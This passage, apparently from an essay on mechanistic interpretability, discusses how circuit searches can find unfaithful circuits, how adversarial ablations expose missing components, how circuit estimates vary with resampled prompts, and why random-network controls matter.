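The first experiment used a nonsense task. The models had learned to complete sentences such as "when Leo ran, he" with the right pronoun. The researcher searched instead for a circuit that would produce "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but there was no reason to expect the model to contain one.

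The second test compared attention in the circuit and the full model. One pronoun circuit kept only one attention head, which attended equally to every word, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit worked because the nodes it kept were nearly inactive on everything except names. In the third test, some nodes had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One node in a question-detecting circuit had clearly different activations for questions and statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them.

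The fourth test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should end in "him". The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender, and the original model got 81% of those sentences right. The researcher ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough error. Many of them got almost every same-gender sentence wrong, so they relied on a rule the model wasn't using.

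Normalisation probably helped the search find circuits that pass the test without computing the answer as the full model does. Suppose the residual stream has a size of 20, of which 2 supports the right answer. After division by the size, the support is 0.1. If pruning cuts the size to 2.5 and the support to 0.5, the support after division doubles to 0.2. When the researcher froze the divisors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger. The larger model's circuits then did better on same-gender sentences, but the smaller model's did worse, so freezing was not a complete remedy.

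One reply attributed the problem to cancellation. Instead of ablating everything outside the circuit at once, it proposed ablating random parts, or the parts whose removal does the most damage. If B and C cancel each other out, a test that sometimes removes only one of them will show that both matter. The commenter added that an adversary choosing the most damaging parts needs limits, because it might otherwise break a good circuit by exploiting noise. For instance, it could be required to use the same ablation pattern for a whole batch of prompts.

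Another exchange concerned earlier work that used a similar search to find sub-networks that performed vision tasks inside networks with random weights. A commenter compared this to finding a usable screw among enough random pieces of metal, which doesn't prevent anyone from recognising what a screw is for. That is fair, but finding a sub-network that can perform a task also doesn't establish that the full network uses it to perform that task.

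The researcher blamed the search, not weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models one by one, far more than in ordinary models. The researcher also expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because the usual way of pruning a graph does not search directly for the best output. Nobody had yet tested this expectation by looking for unfamiliar prompts on which a graph predicts the wrong behaviour.

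### Components that withstand adversarial ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues made random and adversarial ablations part of their method for finding components. They split each weight matrix of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into a sum of matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. The method used about 10,000 of these components, and an average of 205 were important at any one token.

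A second network estimates how important each component is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, removing the component wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant ones, should not change the output. Training therefore scales the unimportant components by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. It also uses gradients to search for the amounts that change the output most. In the example with three contributions, B and C would both count as important, because removing either one alone changes the output.

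Bushnaq and colleagues show how much this matters with the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They first looked for the smallest graph that kept this prediction when they removed everything else, and found one with six components. Four carried the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detected the verb and favoured a pronoun. When they repeated the search with random and adversarial ablations, the graph grew to 150 components. The table gives the probability of "her" when they changed the components outside each graph in different ways.

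| Components outside the graph | Graph of 6 | Graph of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| All intact (the original model) | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Reduced by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Reduced by the most damaging amounts found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph is readable and still works when "lady" replaces "princess", but it gives "her" a much higher probability than the model does, which suggests that it leaves out components that support other words. The adversarial test confirms that some omitted components can change the answer completely. A researcher who had only the first two rows would still think the graph explained the prediction.

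Random ablations did not expose the mistake. When hundreds of components are reduced by random amounts, opposing effects may still roughly cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for a graph using random ablations alone and found one with 14 components that failed the adversarial test just as badly. The proposal to ablate random subsets is an improvement in principle, but in this case adversarial ablations were needed to expose the mistake.

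The larger graph is not a complete explanation either. With everything else removed, it gives a probability of 1.000, which is further from the model's 0.586 than the small graph's 0.895, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443. The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. When the researchers reduced the unimportant components by random amounts throughout the model, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training.

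Even a graph that passed every ablation would not be a computational graph, because its arrows leave out the rule that connects one component to another. Suppose A and B are both 1, and the arrow from A to B, calculated as activation times gradient, is also 1. B might equal A, or it might equal (A² + 1)/2. Both rules give the same activations and the same arrow. But if A rises to 3, B becomes 3 under the first rule and 5 under the second. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study these rules in MLPs, and their early results suggest that components interact more simply than they might have.

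### Resampled prompts and random networks

Circuits can also differ because researchers estimate them from a limited number of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation. The exact effect of patching an edge in GPT-2 small typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The gradient estimates from edge attribution patching often varied by more than their average size.

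They then used EAP-IG, the version that uses integrated gradients, to extract circuits from GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. In one experiment, they resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. The table gives the average overlap between circuits and the share of prompts on which a circuit and the full model gave different answers.

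| Change to the prompts | Overlap | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

The rows aren't fully comparable because one of the three tasks had no paraphrases. Still, an overlap of 0.561 means two circuits from the same model, task and method differed in nearly half of their combined edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

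Changing the settings could make an even larger difference. On a task about comparing years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that shared only three edges. They were about equally accurate, and each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts. On the indirect-object task, circuits of six and nine edges shared only one edge, but both disagreed with the model on 69% of the prompts. Two circuits that match the model poorly can easily differ even if only one circuit matches it well, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether the mechanism is unique.

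Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from explanations that are not identifiable. More prompts can make estimates more stable, but they can't distinguish between two circuits that would both pass the test on every possible prompt, just as a larger sample could not tell Wright's chain from its reverse. Distinguishing between those circuits requires a different test.

A method can also produce an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. They had tested so many regions that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for neural networks. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of a language model with random weights to tell positive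 film reviews from negative ones, with partial success. The model had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on the words in each review, which was probably enough for the classifier.

Other researchers have found apparently interpretable sparse-autoencoder features in random transformers, and the exhaustive searches of small networks found circuits in random ones too. A simple control is to run the same method on the trained network and on randomised copies of it. The probability that the trained network would outscore all of 20 random copies by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

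This control tests some claims about an attribution graph better than others. A network with random weights still performs a computation, so an arrow that correctly predicts the effect of an ablation in it is not a false discovery. But if the random network's features receive equally convincing labels, the labels in the trained network's graph are poor evidence that the trained network has learned those concepts. Beating a random network is also a weak test, because all 85 circuits in the XOR network could pass it and remain just as hard to choose between.

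### Useful predictions without a unique explanation

One response is to stop looking for a single right explanation and ask only whether an explanation is useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view. Researchers choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact whether one explanation does better than another. If several do equally well, the researchers should report all of them, or at least say that they exist.

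On this view, the two circuits with 96 edges in common need not be a problem for someone who only wants to predict which name GPT-2 prefers, since either circuit will do. But someone who wants to know which edges to change would get a different answer from each circuit. The disagreement is also a problem for anyone who believes that the network has one true algorithm, because no one can claim to have found that algorithm until the evidence singles it out.

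Bushnaq and colleagues take a similarly practical view of adversarial ablations, and suggest requiring an explanation to survive the ablations that people are likely to perform when they study or edit the model. Requiring complete robustness may be too strict, because an adversary can combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one.

A claim that a graph is useful still needs controls. Suppose a graph helps someone choose which features to inhibit, and inhibiting them changes the model's answer. If equally strong changes to randomly chosen features work just as well, the graph contributed nothing. Requiring an explanation to predict less also doesn't make it more certain. Every circuit that correctly predicts both the model's answers and the effects of ablations also predicts the answers alone, but so do many circuits that are wrong about the ablations.
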